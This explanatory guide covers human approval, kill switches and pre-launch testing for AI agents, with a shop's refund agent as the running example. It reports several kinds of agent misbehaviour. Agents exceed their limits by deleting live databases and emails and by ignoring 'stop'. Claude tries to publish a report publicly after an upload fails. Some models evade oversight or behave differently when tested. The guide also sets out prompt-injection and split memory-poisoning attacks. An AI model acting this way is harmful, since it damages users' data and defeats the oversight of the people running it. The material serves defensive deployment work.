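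| Refusal by default | A refund stays unpaid if nobody is there to approve it | Answers to questions |

An alert is useful only if it leads to action. IMDA suggests reviewing low-priority alerts at a set time and halting the agent for serious ones until a person has reviewed them. For example, one blocked lookup could wait until the evening, but ten in a minute should pause the agent automatically, because the manager may be away.

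Employees can take over from the agent only if they can still do the work, and IMDA warns that they may forget how to perform a task once agents have taken it over. Even if they remember, at three minutes a request, one employee can handle only 200 requests in a 10-hour day, a fifth of what the agent handles, so the shop should decide in advance which customers to help first.

### Where to ask for approval

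An approval point must come before the effect it is meant to prevent. If the agent asks for approval after a payment has gone out or a message has arrived, it "records consent too late" (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026, *When Agents Act Unwatched*).

The shop has already scored its agent's actions, and the scores point to four kinds that deserve a pause:

- **Irreversible:** a refund by bank transfer because the customer's card has expired.
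- **High-value:** any refund above $100.
- **Unusual:** a third refund to the same customer in a month.
- **Outward-facing:** an email that admits legal liability or promises money beyond the refund.

The last category has to be narrow, since a rule covering all outgoing mail would produce 1,000 approvals a day.

A shop that buys an agent may struggle to find out where its approval points are. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents that Shi and DiFranzo examined, 40 clearly described the agents' access to tools, but only 6 clearly described where the checkpoints were, and 2 how to recover from a mistake. Vendors may have controls that they don't describe publicly, so the shop should ask for a list of them and try each one.

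### What the approver needs to see

Even a well-placed approval point can fail if the request leaves out information the approver needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note in a supplier's file leads the agent to fill its report with the individual invoices instead. When the agent requests approval to email the report, the tool, recipient and file name all look fine, but the request doesn't show what the file contains.

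Under one proposal, an approval screen would repeat the user's original restriction word for word and show the exact action, as recorded by software outside the agent. It would also state the combined effect of that action and the earlier steps, with links to the evidence. If the details changed after approval, the system would check again.

To test this, 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's rules. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

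| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

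Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The gain from organising it better is uncertain, because after statistical adjustment the plausible range runs from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Still, the best screen took less time than the full log. Worryingly, people who had all the facts, clearly arranged, still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

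For the shop, a good request might look like this:

```
ACTION    Refund $180 to the card that paid for order A-620
EFFECT    Brings this customer's refunds to $410 in 30 days
          Money leaves one hour after approval; the shop can
          get it back only if the customer agrees
REASON    Agent's claim: tea set arrived broken
EVIDENCE  Photo attached; courier recorded no damage
WHY ASK   Refund is above $100
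OPTIONS   Approve / change the amount / send a replacement /
          ask for more evidence / refuse / refuse and close claim
```

Ordinary software should fill in every field on the approval screen except the agent's reason, which the screen labels as the agent's claim. Otherwise a hijacked agent could describe a $180 refund as a $30 one.

The screen has two ways to refuse, one for a single action and one for a whole approach. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, recommend this separation in *Let the Agent Do It?* After an employee refuses a $180 refund, the agent might reasonably propose $90, but it should stop trying if the employee thinks the claim is false.

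### CodeBuddy's default permissions

Tencent's engineers use CodeBuddy, an agent that plans, writes, tests and deploys code. IMDA's case study lists its defaults:

| Action | Default |
|---|---|
| Read files and list folders | No approval |
| Edit files | Approval, which lasts for the session |
| Run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system | Approval, which is permanent for that project or command |
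| Make network requests | Approval |
| Use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol | Rules to allow, ask or deny, plus a trust check when a new server first connects |

Users and organisations can loosen these settings for a low-risk project, such as a prototype with no live credentials, and tighten them where the agent can reach secrets or live systems. CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language, which helps users who don't know the syntax. In Tencent's example, a note explains that a database command will create a compressed backup and leave the original unchanged. But if the model that proposes a command also writes the explanation, a prompt injection could corrupt both.

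In Tencent's CodeBuddy, approval to edit files expires with the session, but approval to run a shell command can be permanent, even though shell commands can also change or delete files. Tencent partly compensates by monitoring for suspicious commands. For example, if a developer has permanently approved a command that fetches documentation, and a later version of the command also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again.

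Letting an agent read files without approval also carries a risk. CodeBuddy's defaults would have let the agent at PocketOS read the file that contained the Railway token. They would have required approval for the command or network request that used it, unless someone had already approved such commands permanently. The case study doesn't report how often users approve requests or catch bad ones.

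### How well people review requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not show that users approve them carelessly. But the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than prompts.

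Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding exercise without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This decline is called *approval fatigue*. A related problem, *automation bias*, is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It can affect even someone who sees only one request a day.

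The testers had less reason to be careful than a company's own engineers, since they were working in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also had a product to promote. But independent studies support the same conclusion. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to decide on every action approved 40.3 per cent of the excessive ones.

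That average includes a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88 per cent of participants approved and which would have done little harm. Without that call, the average falls to 32 per cent. About a third of participants still let the assistant read private messages, permanently delete an old timesheet or buy a $25 lounge pass.

Yan also let some participants set rules in advance to allow an action, ask about it or never permit it. These participants blocked excessive actions at a rate about 20 percentage points lower than those who decided every case. They chose "ask" for 81 per cent of their rules, which only postponed the decision, and then approved most of the actions they were asked about.

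In the small study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 users said they chose "Always Allow" to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise against treating repeated approval as a stable preference. A safer button would limit the permission to something specific, such as sending email to addresses at one company.

The damage also occurs outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched to automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a short command to run a script but not what the script would do.

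### Fewer approvals, and automatic checks

With a clear approval screen, the shop's staff might check a refund in two minutes instead of three. Checking all 200 would still take 6 hours 40 minutes a day. Checking only the riskiest 10 per cent would take 40 minutes. Those 20 refunds might be the ten above $100 and ten others that look unusual.

The safety of this approach also depends on how well the shop picks the refunds to check. Suppose 10 of the 200 refunds are wrong, and a tired employee who checks them all catches two of the errors. If the riskiest 20 refunds include six of the wrong ones, and a fresher employee catches half of those, the shop stops three errors with a tenth of the work. If they include only two, it stops one. The shop can find out how well it is picking by also checking five of the remaining 180 at random each day, which takes another ten minutes.

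Isolation can also reduce the number of approvals needed. GovTech lets developers run their coding agents in a sandbox built into the operating system, where the agents can carry out some commands without approval. GovTech did this to reduce the mental load on approvers.

IMDA recommends tracking two measures of how well approval works. The *override rate* is how often people reject or modify what the agent proposes, and a low rate may mean they approve without thinking. *Response time* is how long they take to decide, and very quick decisions may indicate fatigue or automation bias.

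A low override rate is ambiguous, though. If staff reject 20 of 1,000 requests, or 2 per cent, the agent may have made 20 mistakes and staff caught them all, or it may have made 100 and they caught a fifth. To find out which is more likely, the shop could plant plainly wrong requests, as Anthropic did, which the payment system would never carry out. If staff approve 15 of 20 planted requests, they are probably missing many real mistakes. Staff should know that such tests take place, but not when.

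Response time is also hard to interpret on its own. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the fastest group of volunteers did worst, but volunteers with the best screen were both faster and more accurate than those with the full log. A two-second approval is suspicious mainly when the screen takes longer than that to read, for example ten seconds.

The other response to fatigue is to have software do the checking. In Anthropic's experiment, its automatic check, which uses a classifier to judge each tool call, blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 per cent. The testers caught only six that it missed, so having people review every command as well would have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6 per cent.

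Evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

An automatic check can also fail under attack. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's check with synthetic attacks, and after improvements it still missed 7 per cent of them. An agent may also try another route when a call is blocked or fails. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The check blocked this and asked the user what to do.

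For the shop, the sensible combination is an automatic check on every action, human review of the few that could cost a lot, and caps that still apply if both fail. Anthropic likewise still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### The EU's human-oversight duty

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems (European Commission, *Article 14*). According to the main requirements quoted in SafeguardsAI's *EU AI Act Implementation Guide*, overseers must be able to interpret a system's output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse the output. They must also be able to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure.

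Like the Act's logging duties, this one doesn't apply until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The EU delayed it partly because technical standards were late, but the new dates are fixed and companies shouldn't count on another extension.

The duty would probably cover a hiring agent but, again, not the shop's support agent. X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's case studies, keeps people in charge of shortlisting and final selection. It shows them each candidate's score and the reasons for the ranking, and trains them to notice when the agent has misread an unusual career. But a recruiter who looks only at the top ten will still miss a good candidate whom the agent ranked fiftieth.

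Telling reviewers about automation bias is a weak remedy, because it doesn't make the fiftieth prompt of the day any easier to read. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. One such cause is each reviewer's workload, which the employer sets and the provider may be unable to influence.

The Australian Government's technical standard similarly requires government agencies to have a person either approve actions ("in the loop") or watch and be ready to intervene ("on the loop").

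### When nobody can approve

IMDA recommends denying an agent's actions by default when supervisors are unreachable, or when the agent attempts something new that no approval policy covers. Suppose the only person at a shop who can approve large refunds leaves at five, the agent works until seven, and a request for $180 that needs approval arrives at six. The shop shouldn't count the lack of an answer as consent, however long the customer waits.

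When a program runs a recent version of Anthropic's Claude Code without setting a permission mode, calls that need approval fail unless someone has permitted them in advance, for example through a rule.

At the shop, the refund would stay in a queue and the customer would get a message saying that an employee will decide the next day. Before paying, the system should check the order again, since another employee may have sent a replacement in the meantime. An attacker could still flood the queue with false claims to delay real ones, but wouldn't get any money that way.

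Refusing a protective action can cause harm. If a customer reports a stolen card at six in the evening, freezing a refund to that card shouldn't wait until morning. The shop can permit a few such actions in advance, as long as they only hold back money or information and an employee can easily reverse them.

### Stopping the agent in order

The manager may have to stop everything. Closing the chat window may not stop the agent, because the window only displays the conversation. The agent's software usually runs on a server, where it can keep using its tokens and running its sub-agents and queued jobs.

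Typing "stop" is unreliable too, since it only gives the model more text to read. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Some models have also resisted or evaded oversight in tests, so stopping an agent must not depend on its cooperation.

The switch therefore belongs in software that the agent can't change. Suppose the manager presses it at 11:00 on an ordinary morning:

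1. **Block new actions.** The checker refuses every call from every copy of the agent, and the payment system and mail server stop accepting the agent's requests. This comes first because it is the fastest way to prevent further harm.
2. **Revoke credentials.** The authorisation server cancels the agent's tokens and issues no new ones. Some services may accept an existing token until it expires, which for the shop's tokens takes up to five minutes. The block in the first step covers that gap, while revocation protects against any route that bypasses the checker.
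3. **Halt sub-agents and queued jobs.** The parcel-tracking agent stops, as do long-running tasks such as watching a late parcel until Friday. About 20 refunds are in their one-hour hold and 17 emails in their ten-minute hold. The shop freezes them instead of deleting them, because most are probably legitimate.
4. **Bring half-finished work to a safe state.** One customer may have received a refund but no email. Another refund may have gone to the bank just before the block, with no reply yet. Staff must ask the bank whether it paid before they try again, or the customer may get the money twice.
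5. **Preserve the records.** Staff copy the logs, the agent's memory, the text the model had read and the frozen queues. The log should keep running throughout the stop, and nobody should restart or wipe the agent's machine until the copies are complete.

The fourth step is the hardest to automate. An agent that has lost its credentials can't deal with its unfinished tasks, and the shop wouldn't want a hijacked agent to try. Someone has to write the procedure before launch, including which tasks to complete, which to cancel and who decides. The procedure for a refund might take a page. An agent that moves stock between warehouses would need a longer one, since stopping halfway could leave goods missing from both warehouses' records.

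A full shutdown is often unnecessary. If the agent is paying wrong refunds but answering questions correctly, the manager can block only the refund tool. If it might be leaking customer data, the manager should stop it entirely and investigate afterwards, because each further answer could expose more data.

Any employee should be able to press the switch, because an unnecessary stop delays some replies, while waiting half an hour could cost the shop $2,000 in refunds. Restarting should be harder. The agent's owner should first find the cause, correct it and check the frozen refunds, since switching the agent back on would otherwise release them all.

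## Testing the limits and deciding whether to launch

Before launch, the shop needs to run six tests to check whether the caps, logs and off switch work. It should write down what counts as a pass before it runs them, because a team with a launch date may find excuses for a result it has already seen.

| Test | What the tester does | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions | Uses the agent's real credentials to attempt everything the agent shouldn't do, such as paying a $51 refund or opening another customer's record | The database, payment system or mail server refuses every attempt, and the log contains each refusal |
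| Permissions | Lists the rights each credential carries and compares them with the approved list | No credential carries a right that is missing from the approved list |
| Hostile instructions | Hides commands in complaints, courier replies and saved notes | No forbidden action takes effect in any run, even if the model tries to obey |
| Stop | Presses the off switch under a full simulated load, with refunds waiting and a sub-agent running | No new action after five seconds, no working token after five minutes, and the refunds stay frozen |
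| Restore | Deletes a test database and rebuilds it from the latest backup | All 200,000 records return within two hours, and no customer gets a second refund |
| Reconstruction | Asks a colleague who missed the tests to explain one refund from the log alone | Within 30 minutes, the colleague correctly names the agent's version, the request, the rule that allowed the refund and the result |

The first test bypasses the model. If a tester asks the agent to open another customer's record and it declines, this shows only that the model behaved well once. The database might still have allowed the lookup. Staff can run most of the tests in an isolated copy of the system, but its settings may differ from the live ones, so they should repeat the forbidden actions on the live system just before launch, using two invented customers.

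In the third test, the shop should also count how often the model tried to obey. This count matters most where no fixed rule can help, such as in the wording of a reply. The attacks should suit the agent's job. IMDA describes how Google and three Singapore agencies tested an agent whose work included questioning other companies' chatbots. In one test, a malicious chatbot put instructions in its answers, and the agent sometimes opened web addresses it was told to visit.

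An agent that serves several groups of users needs a wider permissions test. City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, had the consultancy Knovel Engineering test an internal agent using seven user accounts across four areas of data, or 28 combinations. In one test, Knovel logged in as a user with access only to property data and, over several questions, moved towards asking about a hotel's revenue. It compared the replies with those that authorised users received. Knovel also gave the agent partly correct copies of the agent's instructions to see whether it would fill in the rest.

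An agent that refuses everything would pass most of these tests, so the shop also has to replay ordinary requests and check that the agent still handles them.

### OpenClaw as a worked case

IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) applies Singapore's framework to the open-source assistant from the gym-booking incident. The case study draws on the experience of GovTech, Microsoft, Tencent and others, but offers advice rather than test results. By late April, a public database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw and its developers had released more than 100 updates, so a clean test of one version is weak evidence about the next.

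Suppose the shop wants OpenClaw to tidy a folder of product photos, compile a weekly stock report and take requests over Slack. The shop installs it on a separate computer under a dedicated account. By default, OpenClaw has all the rights of the account that installed it, so an employee first tries to open a file outside the permitted folders, which the operating system should block.

The employee tests the network restrictions next. The shop has written a rule that blocks all but a few approved addresses, but IMDA warns that other settings on the system may prevent such a rule from taking effect. Reading the rule wouldn't reveal this, so the employee has to try an unapproved address from inside the agent's environment.

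To test approvals, IMDA suggests asking the agent to "clean up the folder". The agent should list the files it would delete and wait for approval. The employee then refuses approval and checks that every file is still there. A colleague with no authority over the folder should make the same request, because OpenClaw may accept instructions from anyone in a shared Slack channel.

The approval test also needs a long version, because a five-minute test would probably miss failures that appear only after the agent summarises its conversation history. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) recounts the case of the safety researcher whose emails OpenClaw deleted. She believed that the agent had lost her instruction to wait for approval when it summarised their conversation.

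Attacks through memory also take time. In IMDA's example, one planted note is an instruction to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing reports, and another is an instruction to export any such collection to an outside backup. Each looks harmless, but together they make the agent send the data to an attacker. To test for this, the employee should plant the two notes on different days, restart the agent and then ask for the stock report.

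The restart also shows whether the logs are preserved, because OpenClaw by default keeps them in a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart. If yesterday's entries are gone, the shop has to move the log to a permanent folder. IMDA says that an agent able to disable its own off switch, network rules or logging "is not contained", so the employee should try to disable all three from the agent's account.

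Finally, the employee rebuilds the agent from a clean copy and checks that the planted notes are gone. The notes may survive if the shop restores the software but reconnects the old memory.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the shop's support agent handles 300 test refunds without a mistake. If it fails at a rate *p*, independently each time, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − *p*)^300. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1 per cent:

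```
(1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 0.05
```

So 1 per cent is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. An agent that failed more often would produce 300 clean results less than one time in 20. For large tests, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives almost the same answer. At 200 refunds a day, the bounds look like this:

| Clean, independent trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this still permits |
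|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 19 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 2 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 every five days |
| 18,000 | 0.017% | 1 a month |

One copy of the agent could run 18,000 trials in 180 hours at its normal pace. Checking the results is harder because someone has to work out the right answer for each trial in advance.

The trials must also be independent. If the shop writes 30 complaints and runs each ten times, it gets 300 results, but these show little more than 30 trials would if failures depend mainly on the complaint. If one run fails and the shop rewrites the instructions, the count should start again, because the other 299 results came from the old instructions.

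The bound is even less reliable against attackers, because they don't send random requests. Suppose one wording in 10,000 makes the agent pay a false claim. A test of 300 random wordings has a 3 per cent chance of including one that works, but an attacker who finds one can use it every time. The bound also assumes that live requests resemble the test requests, which may stop being true at Christmas, when more complaints concern gifts. It may also stop holding as soon as the supplier updates the model, or may never have held if the agent recognised the test and behaved differently.

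Enforced limits are easier to check. At launch, the shop's refund rule has five conditions, such as an open ticket and an amount of no more than $50. Each is either true or false, so a tester can try all 32 combinations in an afternoon. The checker should send one combination to an employee for approval and refuse the other 31. Its decision depends only on these conditions, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording the complaint.

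Even this is conclusive only for the rule itself. The tester still has to try amounts just above and below $50, send requests from several copies of the agent at once, and look for routes that bypass the checker.

### Signs of a limit that exists only on paper

A reviewer who didn't build the agent can often spot a limit that isn't real:

- The only evidence for it is a sentence in the agent's instructions.
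- Nobody can produce a log entry in which it refused something.
- The agent's own account can change it or switch it off.
- The credential allows more than the policy document does.
- The system checks the permission only when the agent starts, as in the support-desk example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners.
- The list of permitted tools or addresses is older than the agent's latest tool.
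- Temporary access has no end date, or its owner has left the company.
- Staff have practised approving requests, but nobody has checked what the agent does after a refusal.

Each of these is a reason to repeat the relevant test before anyone relies on the limit, though none proves that the agent will cause harm.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

IMDA suggests that senior leaders set the permitted uses and limits, product teams test the agent, and security teams look for ways to attack it. PwC Singapore divides the work similarly for an agent that drafts reports. The person who owns the use case remains accountable, while a separate technology risk team advises on controls.

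At the shop, the head of customer service owns the agent, but the managing director should sign the launch decision. The person who signs needs to be able to refuse the launch and to control the money that would cover a loss. The developer shouldn't sign alone, because the developer has the most to gain from approval.

The file for the launch decision should contain a map of what the agent can affect, the risk scores, the permissions that were approved and those the agent actually has, every test result including the failures, and the procedure for stopping the agent. It should also state each remaining risk in concrete terms, because the director can't base a decision on a phrase like "low residual risk". For example, the entry for false claims might give a maximum loss of $8,000 a day once the agent pays refunds on its own, name the employee who looks for repeat claimants, and expire on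 1 March.

The director can accept losing the shop's own $8,000 more easily than exposing a customer's address, because the customer bears that harm and has no say in the decision. The shop should require stronger evidence for risks to customers than for risks to its own money. It should also tell customers what the agent can see and whom to contact if something goes wrong.

### Widening access in stages

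IMDA recommends a gradual rollout, in which an organisation limits the agent's users, its tools or the systems it can reach. GovTech is now entering the second phase of its coding agent rollout, extending the agents to developers in other government agencies, and then to vendors and contractors. It is adding outside connections one at a time, starting with the design tool Figma.

The shop could use four stages:

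| Stage | Customers | What the agent may do | What the shop needs before moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None directly | Draft replies and refunds for employees to carry out | Two weeks of drafts that staff rarely have to correct |
| 2 | One in ten | Answer delivery questions alone; pay refunds up to $50 with approval | No forbidden action, and a successful stop during working hours |
| 3 | All | The same, but with approved refunds up to $100 | 3,000 refunds in a row without a known error |
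| 4 | All | Pay refunds up to $100 alone, within the hourly and daily caps | A fresh review every three months |

The third stage raises the refund amount while employees still approve each refund, so the shop doesn't introduce larger refunds and remove approval on the same day. At 200 a day, 3,000 refunds take 15 days. These refunds are better evidence than 3,000 laboratory trials because they involve real customers. But tired approvers miss errors, so someone else should check a random sample before the shop concludes that the run was free of errors.

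The shop should reopen the assessment when it changes the model, the tools, the data sources or the users. With a new model, it has to repeat its tests with both hostile instructions and ordinary requests, because the old results came from a model that behaves differently. It should redraw the map when it adds a tool, since the new tool may combine dangerously with the existing ones. A new data source may bring in text that strangers can write, and a new group of users may have different rights or reasons to attack. The shop should also lock the model's version in its settings where the supplier allows it, or the model could be updated without the shop's approval.

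IMDA suggests a lighter review for minor changes such as refined prompts, and a full review for model updates or greater autonomy. This is sensible only if the important limits are enforced outside the model, because rewording a prompt can remove a limit that exists only there.

### Whether limits reduce incidents

Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) offers evidence for least privilege. Among organisations whose AI systems had more access than they needed, 76 per cent reported an incident, compared with 17 per cent of those that applied least privilege. Teleport sells identity and access software, and it commissioned the survey from Eleven Market Research, which interviewed 205 security and infrastructure leaders by telephone in December 2025.

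Chance probably doesn't explain the gap. Teleport doesn't publish the sizes of the two groups, but an overall incident rate of 59 per cent implies about 146 over-privileged organisations and 59 others. The 17 per cent would then represent about ten organisations, which is a small number, but a 76 per cent rate would have given about 45.

It is less clear what the answers measure. The 59 per cent consists of 35 per cent with a confirmed incident and 24 per cent that only suspected one. Teleport doesn't split the two groups into confirmed and suspected incidents. The survey also covers AI in infrastructure generally, including systems that search internal documents. The reported question about access was whether an AI system had more than a person would get for the same work, which isn't quite the same as having more than it needs.

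Other differences between the organisations could also explain the gap. A company that uses AI heavily may give it more access and have more incidents simply because it uses AI more. Incident rates also varied by industry, from 84 per cent in financial services to 36 per cent in media and entertainment. Cause and effect may also run the other way, if a company discovers that its AI had too much access only when it investigates an incident.

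The same survey found incidents at 72 per cent of organisations that were confident in their AI deployment and 33 per cent of the rest, but this does not show that confidence causes incidents. The link between excessive privileges and incidents is also a correlation among self-reported answers. Teleport (2026) nevertheless wrote in its press release that over-privileged systems "drive" higher incident rates, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* repeated the comparison as a difference in how likely organisations are to have problems. To establish how many incidents least privilege prevents, researchers would need to compare similar organisations before and after they restricted access.

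Another popular figure is 188 cases in which an AI system directly harmed a company's live systems with no attacker involved. It comes from *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), published by Cyera, a data security company. Halamish and Tokarev used prompts to Claude to sort 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, then reviewed the results by hand. They found 344 cases relevant to businesses, including these 188.

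The article lists 59 access failures, 22 data exposures and 137 cases of real-world damage, which add up to 218 and match neither total. Some cases may belong to more than one category, but the article doesn't explain the difference. Its chart also shows 69 deletions, while the text gives 65. Several examples rest on one user's complaint on GitHub. In an earlier version, Halamish and Tokarev wrote that PocketOS had permanently lost some data, although it recovered everything. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) still records significant data loss.

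Case selection is a deeper problem than these errors. Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that their collection favours public, dramatic failures. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 205 of the 290 reports of damaged files came from GitHub, where programmers routinely post complaints. A shop whose support agent overwrites an address has no similar place to report it. Counts also depend on who collects the cases. Channel Dive reports that StackGen, another vendor, found "at least nine" cases since last year of agents wiping data or destroying live systems, in almost 180,000 public records.

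A collection of failures also leaves out the agents that did no harm. If 90 of 100 damaging agents lacked an approval step, that would suggest that approval helps, but only if fewer than 90 per cent of all agents lacked one. Halamish and Tokarev write that their recommended controls would have prevented most of the 344 cases, but they didn't test this.

Researchers outside Cyera have since built other collections. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) analyses 695 incidents from two public repositories, one of which Cyera also used, so some cases may overlap with Cyera's. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) catalogued 487 disclosures, including 92 failures without an attacker. They work at Anaconda, a software company, but draw more cautious conclusions than Cyera. Among records of generative systems that acted, 54 per cent of those for fully autonomous agents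 involved real harm, compared with 8 per cent for agents that needed approval. Approval may not explain the difference, because, as Kumar and colleagues point out, the approval group consists almost entirely of researchers' demonstrations and reported vulnerabilities, which rarely involve real harm. They say the registry can't be used to estimate failure rates or the effect of controls.

The best independent evidence comes from an experiment by a Texas A&M University team. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) checked 253 reported incidents against more detailed sources and corrected 76 of them. Of the 72 eligible incidents with real-world harm, 62 had no attacker. The team then used AI agents to rebuild 96 incidents offline, each with a matching version that lacked only the suspected cause.

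One replication rebuilds a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database. In one version, the software's tests use the live database, and current models wiped its records in about half the runs. In the other, the tests use a temporary database, and the live records stayed intact in all 15 runs. Across the replications, five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18 to 33 per cent of runs with the hazard and at most 1 per cent of runs without it.

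The low figure is partly a result of the test's design, because Wang and colleagues required that even a reckless agent do no harm in the matching version. But an enforced limit works in the same way. The 18 to 33 per cent is more informative because it shows how often current models still make the mistake when nothing prevents it. It doesn't predict how often the shop's agent will fail, because the researchers chose situations that had already gone wrong. The shop could use the same method by running its own agent in two test copies, one with the planned limit and one without.
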